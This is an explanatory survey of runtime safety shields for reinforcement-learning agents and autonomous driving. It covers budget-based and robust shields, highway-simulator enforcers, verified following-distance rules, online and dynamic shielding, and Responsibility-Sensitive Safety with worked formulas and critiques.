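In the two-room example, the agent starts with a risk budget of q = 0.5. Policy A assigns a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5, so the shield accepts it. Policy B does the reverse and is also accepted. Policy C would need a budget of 1 in both rooms, which exceeds 0.5 on average, so the shield rejects it before the coin is tossed.

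With this arrangement, every policy the shield accepts is safe during and after training, and the agent can still come arbitrarily close to the best reward that any safe policy achieves. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues, whose shields receive only the history and the current choice. However, the agent must be built to manage a budget, and the guarantee requires a finite model with exact probabilities for everything relevant to safety.

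### Probabilities estimated from data

Exact probabilities are rarely available, and estimates contain errors. If no collision occurs in ten trials, the simplest estimate of its probability is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 31%. The upper limit falls to 0.37% after 1,000 trials without a collision and to about 0.02% after 20,000.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from such intervals. The shield uses the same kind of budget, but the condition must hold for the worst probabilities inside the intervals. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy the shield accepts meets the limit. The designer chooses the confidence level for the intervals. The paper uses 95% for the whole model, which requires wider intervals than those in the example above.

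The designer must also know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for every transition that can, because no number of trials can prove that an unseen transition is impossible. If that minimum is 1%, enough samples make it very unlikely that a transition has been missed.

The experiments compared this robust shield with one that treats the estimates as exact, on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. The shield based on exact estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when it had few or a moderate number of samples. The robust shield met the limit throughout, and its rewards rose as more samples narrowed the intervals. With too few samples on a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no shield existed. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, so the proof is much stronger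 evidence than the measurements. The method sampled every action in every state from a simulator, up to 20,000 times each. If the simulator does not match the real environment, the confidence level applies only to the simulator.

The shield in *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model. It limits an expected total cost, such as the number of steps spent in a forbidden area, with later costs counting less. A neural network called a critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost after each action. If the estimate for the agent's choice exceeds the budget, the shield picks at random between that choice and the action with the lowest estimate, with probabilities set to meet the budget. Suppose the agent's choice has an expected cost of 8, the safest action has an expected cost of 2 and the budget is 5. Ignoring the discount on later costs, the shield executes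 each with probability one half, so the expected cost is 5.

The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If its largest error over all states and actions is Δ, and each step's cost counts γ times as much as the previous step's, the expected cost can exceed the initial budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, as large as the entire cost limit in some of the paper's experiments. Nobody can measure the largest error of a neural network over a continuous range of states, so the bound shows how safety depends on the critic but in practice gives no number to rely on. The proof that the method can reach the best safe reward also covers only deterministic environments.

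The method still did well in six simulated robot tasks. Its average cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training in two running tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period in two circling tasks. The two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal were harder. Average costs stayed below the cost limit, but in one of these tasks the spread across the three training runs extended above it. The only method that was safer in these two tasks earned almost no reward.

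## A simulated highway: shields from the literature applied to driving

Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a toy car that drove around an empty block. To test shields in traffic, researchers often use highway-env, a simulator in which a learned agent drives among other cars on a straight highway. At each decision, the agent speeds up, slows down, keeps its speed and lane, or moves one lane to the left or right. The simulator supplies the positions and speeds of nearby cars, so no perception software has to detect them.

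ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, used a version of this simulator in a case study. Entrants received a written specification and pre-trained agents for a single-lane and a three-lane highway, and had to prevent collisions. Each highway came with an ordinary agent, trained with rewards for speed and keeping right and penalties for collisions, and an adversarial agent, rewarded for crashing, driving fast and changing lanes often.

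### Correcting the agent with a following distance

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, built an enforcer that works as a post-posed shield. At each decision, it reads the positions and speeds of the agent's car and of up to four vehicles ahead, within 200 metres. It enters them into a formal model, runs the model for one step and sends the resulting command to the car. The model is an abstract state machine, which in this case amounts to a few if-then rules:

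- If the gap to the car ahead is no larger than the safe distance, slow down.
- If the gap is much larger than the safe distance, for example by 70%, speed up.
- If the lane to the right is free, move into it. (This applies only on the three-lane road, where it takes priority.)

If no rule applies, the enforcer leaves the agent's action unchanged. The safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which assumes that the agent's car accelerates as hard as it can for one response time before braking, while the car ahead brakes at full force. The enforcer doesn't need to search future states because the distance formula covers the whole period until both cars have stopped.

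A stricter version of the braking rule always assumes the worst case, in which the agent's car is at its maximum speed and the car ahead is standing still. The table shows results from 50 runs per set-up, each lasting up to 100 simulated seconds, with one decision per second.

| Road and agent | Rules | Crashes | Mean distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, ordinary | none | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
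| One lane, ordinary | strict braking | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| One lane, ordinary | braking | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| One lane, ordinary | braking, speeding up | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| One lane, adversarial | none | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| One lane, adversarial | braking | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Three lanes, ordinary | none | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
| Three lanes, ordinary | all three | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| Three lanes, adversarial | none | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
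| Three lanes, adversarial | all three | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

Bombarda and colleagues repeated the tests with two decisions per second. Over both sets of tests, the adversarial agents crashed in all 200 of their runs without the enforcer, while the ordinary agents crashed in 10 of 200, and never on the single-lane road. With the enforcer, there was one crash in 800 runs.

The ordinary single-lane agent had a different fault. It slowed to a stop when no car was in view. The strict braking rule made this worse, because the car quickly fell so far behind that the agent had nothing to follow, and it covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds. The speeding-up rule largely fixed the problem by overriding the agent even though it wasn't doing anything unsafe. A shield as Bloem and colleagues define it may not override safe actions, so the enforcer is partly a driving controller and not only a shield.

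The enforcer added little computing time. In the slowest set-up, it added an average of 6.07 seconds to a run with 200 decisions, or about 30 milliseconds per decision, even though it had to send each request to a separate server program. The agent had half a second between decisions.

The one crash happened on the three-lane road. The enforcer received only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and vehicles in other lanes filled the list. The car ahead in the agent's own lane appeared on the list only when the agent overtook one of the others, which was too late at one decision per second. At two decisions per second, 100 runs with the same agent produced no crash, though a 95% confidence interval still extends to a crash rate of 3.6%. The keep-right rule has a similar gap, because it counts a lane as free if no vehicle is ahead in it and so ignores a faster car coming up from behind.

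Bombarda and colleagues also used a model checker on the rules, which proved, for example, that the next command is to slow down whenever the gap is at or below the safe distance. This shows that the model implements its rules correctly, but only simulations support the claim that the rules prevent collisions.

### A proof for one lane, and a brake that accelerates

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved the missing part for the single-lane road. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They explain it with a car at distance p from a wall, whose controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The car can't reach the wall before the next decision if

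p + T·v > 0.

With p = 10 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, the car may approach at any speed below 20 metres per second. KeYmaera X proves that the car never hits the wall if its controller always satisfies this condition. The condition then serves as a runtime check for any controller, including a neural network.

The highway version has two cars in one lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any time within fixed limits. The agent's car is guaranteed only a minimum braking power, and its controller may run at irregular intervals of up to T seconds. When the agent's car is following, the controller may choose an acceleration only if the car could start braking at the next decision and still stop behind the other car, even if that car brakes as hard as possible from now on. Otherwise the agent's car brakes. Prebet and colleagues proved that this prevents collisions on trips of any length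 if a collision was avoidable at the start. The proof is written with symbols for the speeds, braking limits and response time, so an engineer can insert the values for another car without redoing the proof.

In the specification, the brake action always slows a moving car, but in the simulator, as configured for the supplied agents, it only lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking changes the target to 15 and the car accelerates. The proof does not apply to a car that brakes this way. The Bergamo enforcer uses the same kind of command to slow down, so it presumably has the same weakness, although its tests did not expose it.

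Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that brakes directly and searched it for unsafe decisions. In the default environment, they found 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in 3.6 hours of computation, including one crash that braking would have avoided. A search like this can find dangerous inputs that ordinary simulations miss.

They also had to weaken their shield. It picks the most probable of the network's actions that passes the check, but it normally checks actions only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In early experiments, the simulated traffic departed from the model so often that this condition would have switched the shield off in most states. The final version tests only whether the current positions and speeds are within the range the proof covers. Real traffic is unlikely to fit the model better than a simulator written to a short specification.

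### Checking only what can happen next

A distance formula works for two cars in a lane. With several lanes and more cars, a program usually has to search through possible futures, and computing a shield for every state in advance can take too long. *Online shielding* instead computes the shield during the run, and only for states the system could soon reach. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) proposes it to reduce the computation time, memory use and delays of shields computed in advance.

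The method suits agents that make decisions only now and then, such as a delivery robot that chooses a direction at each junction. When the robot enters a corridor, the shield starts to work on the next junction:

1. It lists where the other robots could be when this robot arrives, with a probability for each case.
2. For every exit from the junction, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the next h steps.
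3. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the exits whose risk is too high compared with the safest one.

If another robot commits to a route in the meantime, the shield can update its results.

In a two-player version of the game Snake, every online computation with a horizon of 17 steps finished within a second. With 20 steps, the average was still below a second but the slowest took about three seconds, and with close to 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. By comparison, Jansen and colleagues' method needed about six hours to prepare a shield with a horizon of 10 steps for a game of similar size. Longer snakes hardly slowed the online computation, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with their length. A table prepared in advance would have to store an answer for every position.

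However, the shield's answer may come late because the method has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait. A robot can stop at a junction, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in the three seconds that the slowest 20-step computation took. If the agent has to decide at every step, as a driver more or less does, the shield also has almost no time to compute between decisions.

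The FOMAAD research project applied a related idea to the ABZ highway in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*. The agent submits its actions in order of preference, much as in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments. The shield copies the current traffic into a formal model of how the cars move. It then runs a model checker on the actions, starting with the agent's first choice, and executes the first one for which the checker finds no violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) treats this kind of ranked check as a standard baseline and includes another in which a rule-based driver takes over from an unsafe agent.

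FOMAAD requires that the time to collision with any other vehicle never fall below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The model checker searches only as far as the next decision, which keeps each search short. In tests on one and three lanes, FOMAAD found that the shield effectively prevented collisions and reduced driving efficiency only slightly.

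Because its horizon is short, the shield can allow an action that leaves the car unable to stop in time, as the one-step check did in the example of the car and the wall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car approaches a stationary queue at 30 metres per second and needs 90 metres to stop. When it is 95 metres from the queue, its controller proposes holding that speed for another second. The car would then be 65 metres away, too close to stop, but the shield allows the action because the time to collision would still be 2.2 seconds. A rule based on stopping distance, like the Bergamo enforcer's, would have made the car brake.

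*Online Model Checking*, from the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), describes a stronger arrangement. Each analysis yields a guarantee for the near future, and the next analysis finishes before that guarantee runs out. If an analysis finds a problem, the system still has time to react under the previous guarantee. For a car, that time must be long enough to stop or get out of the way.

### A shield small enough to read

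For a simplified highway, the whole shield can still be computed in advance. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* for two and three lanes, with the agent's speed either fixed or variable. Their pre-emptive shield keeps a safe distance of 20 metres from other cars and allows no risk of violating this rule over an unlimited horizon. Computing it took between 0.1 and 50 seconds.

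The result is a lookup table with the permitted actions for each state. Nobody can check a table with hundreds of thousands of entries by reading it, so Rieder and colleagues summarise it in decision trees, which lead the reader to an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A top-level tree classifies the current state:

- *safe*, if every action is allowed
- *critical*, if only some actions are allowed
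- *dangerous*, if every action carries too much risk but nothing has gone wrong yet
- *unsafe*, if the rule is already broken

For critical and dangerous states, a smaller tree shows which actions the shield permits. Another diagram shows what could follow from a blocked action. In one example, the shield blocks a car at position 3 from keeping its speed with an obstacle at position 7. The car would next be at position 5 and would then hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

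| Highway model | Table entries | Single tree, nodes | Top-level tree, nodes | Action tree, average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Splitting the explanation helps mainly when the speed varies. With a fixed speed, a single tree for the whole shield is already short. The trees classify every state exactly as the table does. One of them shows, for example, that the agent may not change lanes while another car is beside it. It is less clear whether people find the trees easy to understand, because the study measures only their size and leaves a user test to future work.

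A readable shield can still contain a bad rule. At 29 metres per second, the top speed in the two-lane model, a car covers 20 metres in 0.7 seconds. Whether 20 metres is a safe distance depends on how suddenly other cars can brake in the model, and the trees only explain decisions made under that assumption.

### When the rule changes during the drive

A shield computed in advance is correct for one rule, but obstacles and road closures can change the rule during a drive. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a robot that discovers stationary obstacles as it moves. Covering every combination of 20 possible obstacles would require more than a million shields. The paper's method prepares only 20, one for each obstacle, and combines the relevant ones during the run.

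To combine two shields, the method keeps only the actions that both allow. This can leave a state with no actions, such as a junction where one shield allows only a left turn and the other allows only a right turn. The method marks such a state as unsafe and runs the same backward search as for the traffic-light shield, but most of the computation is already done.

In the experiments, preparation took a few minutes and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield from scratch was up to five times slower.

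An update can also come too late, because the new shield may have no safe action if the robot is already heading for the obstacle it has just detected. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything outside sensor range as unsafe, so the current shield always keeps the robot within the area it can observe. The robot switches to a new shield only once its current state is safe under that shield. A car using this method would never drive too fast to stop within the visible stretch of road. But the method assumes that obstacles don't move, and an update that takes seconds would be too slow on a highway.

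### What carries over to real roads

These shields work because the simulated driver has few actions, the traffic is simple and the positions of other cars are known, none of which is true of real driving.

A shield can test every action when there are at most five. A real planner, however, proposes a trajectory with steering and speed values for several seconds. Even with only 10 steering angles and 10 accelerations to choose from at each of 10 moments, it could propose 10²⁰ trajectories. A shield cannot list the safe ones in advance, so online verification on real vehicles checks the one trajectory the planner has proposed.

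Traffic models grow just as quickly. In Rieder and colleagues' tests, adding one lane and a variable speed made the lookup table about 650 times larger. Cano Córdoba built shields for two cars approaching a crossing and divided the last 100 metres of each road into 2-metre steps, which gives 2,601 combinations of positions. With four other cars instead of one, the same grid would have about 345 million combinations, before counting speeds.

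One way to keep a model small is to limit what the other cars can do. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to study a left turn at an intersection where the other vehicles follow fixed trajectories. After a check of under 3 seconds that a safe route to the goal existed, UPPAAL computed a shield for the turn in 34.8 seconds. With an ordinary reward function, the shield cut learning time from 311 seconds to 16. Much of this apparent speed advantage came from the poor reward, since a more carefully designed one cut learning time to 15 seconds without a shield. In an earlier version of the tool, computing time rose exponentially with the length of the drive.

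In Gu's experiments, the simulated car sometimes came closer to an obstacle than the distance classed as unsafe, even with the shield on. This happened when the controller rounded its measurements to one decimal place and read its sensors only every two time units. The shield was correct for the rounded positions it received, but not for the real ones. More precise measurements and more frequent readings solved the problem, and both are easy to arrange in a simulator.

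A shield can allow for some errors of this kind. Cano Córdoba's shields for the crossing receive the other car's position with a delay and must prevent a collision however that car has braked or accelerated since. If the car can brake or accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, after one second it may be up to 2 metres behind or ahead of where it would be at constant speed, which is a whole step on the grid. The shield can treat all these positions as possible and leave more room, but it cannot do this for a car that the sensors missed.

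The following-distance check is the easiest part to transfer. It needs no table of states and works at any speed, and Prebet and colleagues have proved a version of it for one lane. On a real road, someone still has to choose a value for how hard the car ahead might brake. A cautious value makes the car leave large gaps that other drivers will fill, while an optimistic one weakens the guarantee.

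## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a safe distance worked out by hand

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model of careful driving from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that a car can check while it drives. The model relies on several assumptions, including how hard the car ahead might brake.

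Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wanted an alternative to proving safety by test driving. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one per million hours of human driving, and argue that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean repeating the test.

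RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### The following distance, term by term

The first rule needs a safe distance. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect. The rear car takes a response time t to react and may still be accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking it must apply, until it stops. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The smallest safe gap is

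d = max( 0, v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max) ).

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² at least, and the front car at 8 m/s² at most.

| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·t | rear car's travel at its original speed before it reacts | 10.0 |
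| a·t²/2 | extra travel because it is accelerating | 0.4 |
| (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) | its braking distance from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 |
| v_f²/(2·b_max) | front car's braking distance, subtracted | −25.0 |
| Total | | 43.2 |

The rear car must therefore stay about 43 metres behind, a distance it covers in 2.2 seconds. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
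|---|---|
| none | 43 m |
| response time 0.1 s | 29 m |
| response time 0.83 s | 56 m |
| rear car does not accelerate before braking | 35 m |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| rear car brakes at 3 m/s² or more | 62 m |
| front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| front car could stop instantly | 68 m |
| both cars travel at 30 m/s | 83 m |

The response time of 0.83 seconds is an average from Californian road trials, cited by Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) in *eRSS-RAMP*. Most of the 43 metres, though, comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², the distance would be only 14 metres.

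The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or when both have stopped.

This reasoning fails if the rear car has better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the cars could collide while both are still moving, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point lies behind the front car's. For example, if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 0.9 metres on the front car before it reacts and another 1.5 metres before their speeds match, so it must start at least 2.4 metres behind. Koopman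 and colleagues add a separate formula for this case.

### The proper response, and why it prevents collisions

RSS classes a situation as dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The rear car must then carry out the "proper response". During the response time, it may drive as it likes, as long as it accelerates at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not drive off. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

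The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction over the drive, starting when the gap is safe. No collision can happen while the gap stays safe, since the gap has to become dangerous before it reaches zero. If it becomes dangerous, the rear car begins the proper response. The safe distance is defined so that this response avoids a collision even if the front car brakes at b_max. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill, where it waits until the gap is safe. In both cases the same argument then applies again from a safe gap, so the proof covers a drive of any length.

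On a road with several lanes, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The safe sideways distance is calculated like the lengthwise one, by assuming that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways, with a small margin left between them. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. If it was the sideways distance, because a car drifted towards its neighbour, the two must stop moving closer sideways. If it was the lengthwise distance, because one car approached another from behind, the rear car must brake. Two cars heading towards each other in one lane must both brake, so the safe distance between them is the sum of their stopping distances, which is 136 metres with the values above.

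Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to all pairs of cars, showing that no two collide if every driver follows the rules. They call this result "utopia". The proof requires that a car's duties towards different cars never conflict. Its duty towards each car ahead is only an upper limit on its acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. A rule that also made the front car speed up when another car approached from behind would break the proof, because a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at once.

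### A winning region without a game solver

For a single lane, RSS gives a formula for a shield's winning region. To see this, we have to track how much of the response time is left, because a car already braking needs less room than one that has yet to react.

Let τ be the time left before the rear car must brake. It equals t in normal driving and counts down to zero once the gap becomes dangerous. The gap the car needs is

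D(τ) = v_r·τ + a·τ²/2 + (v_r + a·τ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max).

When τ = t, this is the safe distance before negative values are set to zero. When τ = 0, it is the difference between the two braking distances.

During the proper response, the gap shrinks at a rate of v_r − v_f. The rear car's terms in D(τ) together shrink at a rate of at least v_r, because the car uses up its stopping distance as it travels. The front car's braking distance shrinks at a rate of at most v_f, because the car brakes no harder than b_max. D(τ) therefore falls at least as fast as the gap, so a gap that is at least D(τ) when the response begins remains so throughout.

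In the example, the front car travels 9 metres during the half-second response and slows to 16 m/s, while the rear car travels 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. The gap is now 41.8 metres. The rear car needs another 57.8 metres to stop and the front car another 16, so the rear car closes the whole gap and stops just as it touches the front car.

If the gap is shorter than D(τ), the same sequence of events ends in a crash. Assuming again that the front car has the better brakes, the region is therefore exactly the winning region of a game in which the opponent controls the front car's braking up to b_max, the rear car's acceleration before it reacts, and any braking by the rear car beyond b_min. Algebra gives the distance directly, without the backward search by elimination used in the car-and-wall example.

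*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports this reading with a machine-checked proof in KeYmaera X that the lengthwise rule is safe and optimal. It also derives monitors from the proved model and uses them to compare the model with a simulation.

The algebra greatly reduces computation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that even a crude grid, with ten values for each of six quantities per car, needs 10⁶ᵏ states to describe k cars. With RSS, a car in ordinary lane traffic evaluates the formulas once for each nearby car. However, someone has to find a new formula and proof for each kind of situation, including junctions, car parks and pedestrians, whereas a game solver can work from a model and a rule.

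*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, describes each rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The condition depends only on current quantities, so the car can check it immediately, yet it guarantees that the response will be safe in the future. A rule is therefore easy to turn into a post-posed shield. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a switch transfers control from the ordinary driving software to the proper response when the condition fails. It returns control only when the condition holds with some margin, which should prevent rapid switching at the boundary.

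### Never causing a crash

RSS differs from the shield literature in what it assumes about the opponent. The water tank's abstraction limited the flow to what the pipes could physically carry. In RSS, b_max is the hardest braking a driver may reasonably expect from the front car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the front car may be physically able to brake harder. If it does, the guarantee no longer applies and the rear car may crash.

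RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light by a zebra crossing. An approaching car may drive at normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it can still stop in time, but if it is already too close, it is not responsible for the collision. The fifth rule also requires a car to swerve or brake to make up for someone else's mistake, but only when it can do so without endangering others.

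The argument for this weaker aim is that nobody could drive under a stronger one. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot prevent the cars around it from steering into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. If b_max were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as though it were standing still. In the example, the safe distance would rise from 43 to 68 metres, or 3.4 seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that drivers leave far less room. Many don't keep even a 1.5-second gap, the distance a car travelling at 30 m/s needs to stop when braking at 10 m/s².

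A car joining a road from behind a building can never rule out a hidden vehicle coming fast enough to hit it. RSS therefore lets the driver assume a maximum speed for vehicles that are out of sight, with a higher limit for those that have priority. It allows a similar assumption about a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car.

Under these assumptions, an accident can happen with nobody clearly to blame. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader would brake for anything ahead, but it may now have no room to stop or swerve. The leader broke the rules without being involved in the crash. Such a crash is impossible if every driver follows the rules, but some drivers don't.

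### When the bounds fail

The safe distance does not guarantee that the cars avoid a collision if the front car brakes harder than assumed. In the worked example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 because a child has run into the road. Its stopping distance is then 5 metres shorter than calculated. If the rear car does no more than its proper response, it hits the front car at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. Under RSS the front car is responsible, since it braked harder than the rules allow. A better safeguard would brake the rear car as hard as possible once it detected the hard braking, as the fifth rule suggests.

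Koopman and colleagues, including an engineer from Intel, were working to validate RSS and find that the bounds are hard to set. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but better tyres or brakes can raise that limit, and physics does not cap a tyre's grip at this value. The rear car's own braking ability is also uncertain. Hot or wet brakes, worn tyres and a downhill slope all reduce it, as does a tight bend, because grip used for turning is not available for braking.

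Using the worst value for every parameter is cautious, but it may make the safe distance too long to be practical. If ice cuts the rear car's braking to 1 m/s² while the front car is still on dry road and can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance in the example exceeds 200 metres. But a gap calculated for a dry road is too short if the rear car reaches the ice after it has started to brake, even though both cars followed the rules.

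Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety in each with its own limits. They prefer this to putting probability distributions into the formulas, which could lose the benefit of a proof. The uncertainty then lies in whether the car has recognised which region it is in, so much of the difficulty moves to the sensors and to the moments when conditions change.

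Critics also find RSS too cautious in ordinary conditions. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) says that such frameworks give guarantees under idealised assumptions and may make real vehicles overly conservative. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, uses a variant in which cars react instantly and brake as hard as they physically can. If both cars in the example could brake at 8 m/s², the variant's safe distance would be zero. RSS thus treats as dangerous a wide range of gaps at which an ideal driver could still avoid a crash.

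Some researchers have tried to shorten the distance. According to Lin and colleagues, one modified version replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's most recent positive acceleration and adds a fixed gap at standstill. Others chose the parameters from recorded highway traffic. Both approaches produce more natural driving. However, traffic data show only how drivers usually behave, and the proof depends on the hardest braking that ever occurs.

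### RSS as a shield for driving policies

The highway enforcer of Bombarda and colleagues, a shield, takes its safe distance from RSS. Lin and colleagues cite a study by He and others that used RSS as a mask on a reinforcement-learning agent during both training and testing. Another study, by Hu and others, combined RSS with a lane-changing model and a learned driver.

Recent work applies RSS to neural networks that drive directly from sensor data. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) takes its lengthwise margins from RSS and changes the network's command only when that command is unsafe. By contrast, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) puts RSS into the reward, so that the agent learns to keep a safe distance. This may produce smoother driving, but it does not stop the agent from choosing an unsafe action.

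*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares RSS with a learned safeguard. In simulation, both supervised the Gipps model, a hand-written formula for following other cars, and could intervene only by braking.

| Safeguard | Collisions per 1,000 km in the tests | Estimated collisions per million km of natural driving |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 8.5 | 8.0 |
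| Learned | 7.5 | 4.8 |

The learned safeguard also reduced hard braking by 37%. It did better largely because it took account of surrounding vehicles and avoided collisions with the one behind. RSS makes the following driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, so a car can brake as RSS requires and still be hit from behind. The learned safeguard had fewer crashes, but it has no formal proof of safety, and neither safeguard prevented every collision.

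*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019) likewise argues that rules like RSS are not enough when other drivers behave unexpectedly. It adds a neural network, trained on past driving data, that predicts future states so that the agent can avoid dangerous ones, though some collisions still occurred. It seems sensible to combine the two, using the network to anticipate danger and the formula to set a minimum distance that the network can't reduce.

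Engineers can also use RSS to assess responsibility for a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) searches simulations for collisions and uses the rules to work out who failed to respond properly. This helps engineers separate faults in their own software from crashes it could not have avoided. According to the paper, it is unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the rules all the time.

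### What a runtime check costs

In *Safe and Protected*, Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks the RSS distances every 100 milliseconds. They measured its speed on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, the computer that handles object detection in their prototype vehicle. Over 2,000 cycles, recording new data took an average of 207 microseconds and evaluating the rules took 81. Together, the two steps used about 0.3% of the available time, well within the 1% that Hoffmann and colleagues report. These averages leave out the time needed to detect the surrounding objects, but they show that evaluating a formula takes far less time than the online searches that took a second or more.

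A separate test used CARLA, a driving simulator, to examine what happens when the car's own abilities change. In the simulator, RSS overrides the planned speed and steering angle whenever a distance is too short. Ordinary RSS uses fixed values for braking and steering, but an electric car may shut down its drive system to protect an overheating or overcharged battery.

The extended version receives a warning before the shutdown. If the car is travelling at speed v and will lose its brakes in T seconds, it must brake at v/T or harder to stop in time. In the simulation, the warning came one second before the shutdown, just as the car was about to overtake. With ordinary RSS, the car began to overtake, lost power and stopped outside its lane with locked wheels, whereas with the extended version it braked early and stopped in its lane.

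With one second of warning, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) or less. At higher speeds the method has to find an evasive manoeuvre, and there may not be one. The method also needs an accurate prediction of the fault, which the simulation supplied.

A car could also respond more slowly if part of its driving software ran on a remote computer. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to assess software offloaded in this way. Adding half a second to the original response time would lengthen the 43-metre gap to 63 metres.

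All these checks take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, and errors in perception need a different kind of safeguard.

### IEEE 2846

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because these values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. The closest equivalent so far is IEEE 2846-2022, a technical standard that IEEE, a professional association for engineers, published in April 2022 and lists as active (IEEE, 2022).

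The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, for a given set of scenarios. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build a safety model, but they do not have to use RSS, and the standard does not prescribe a following distance. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

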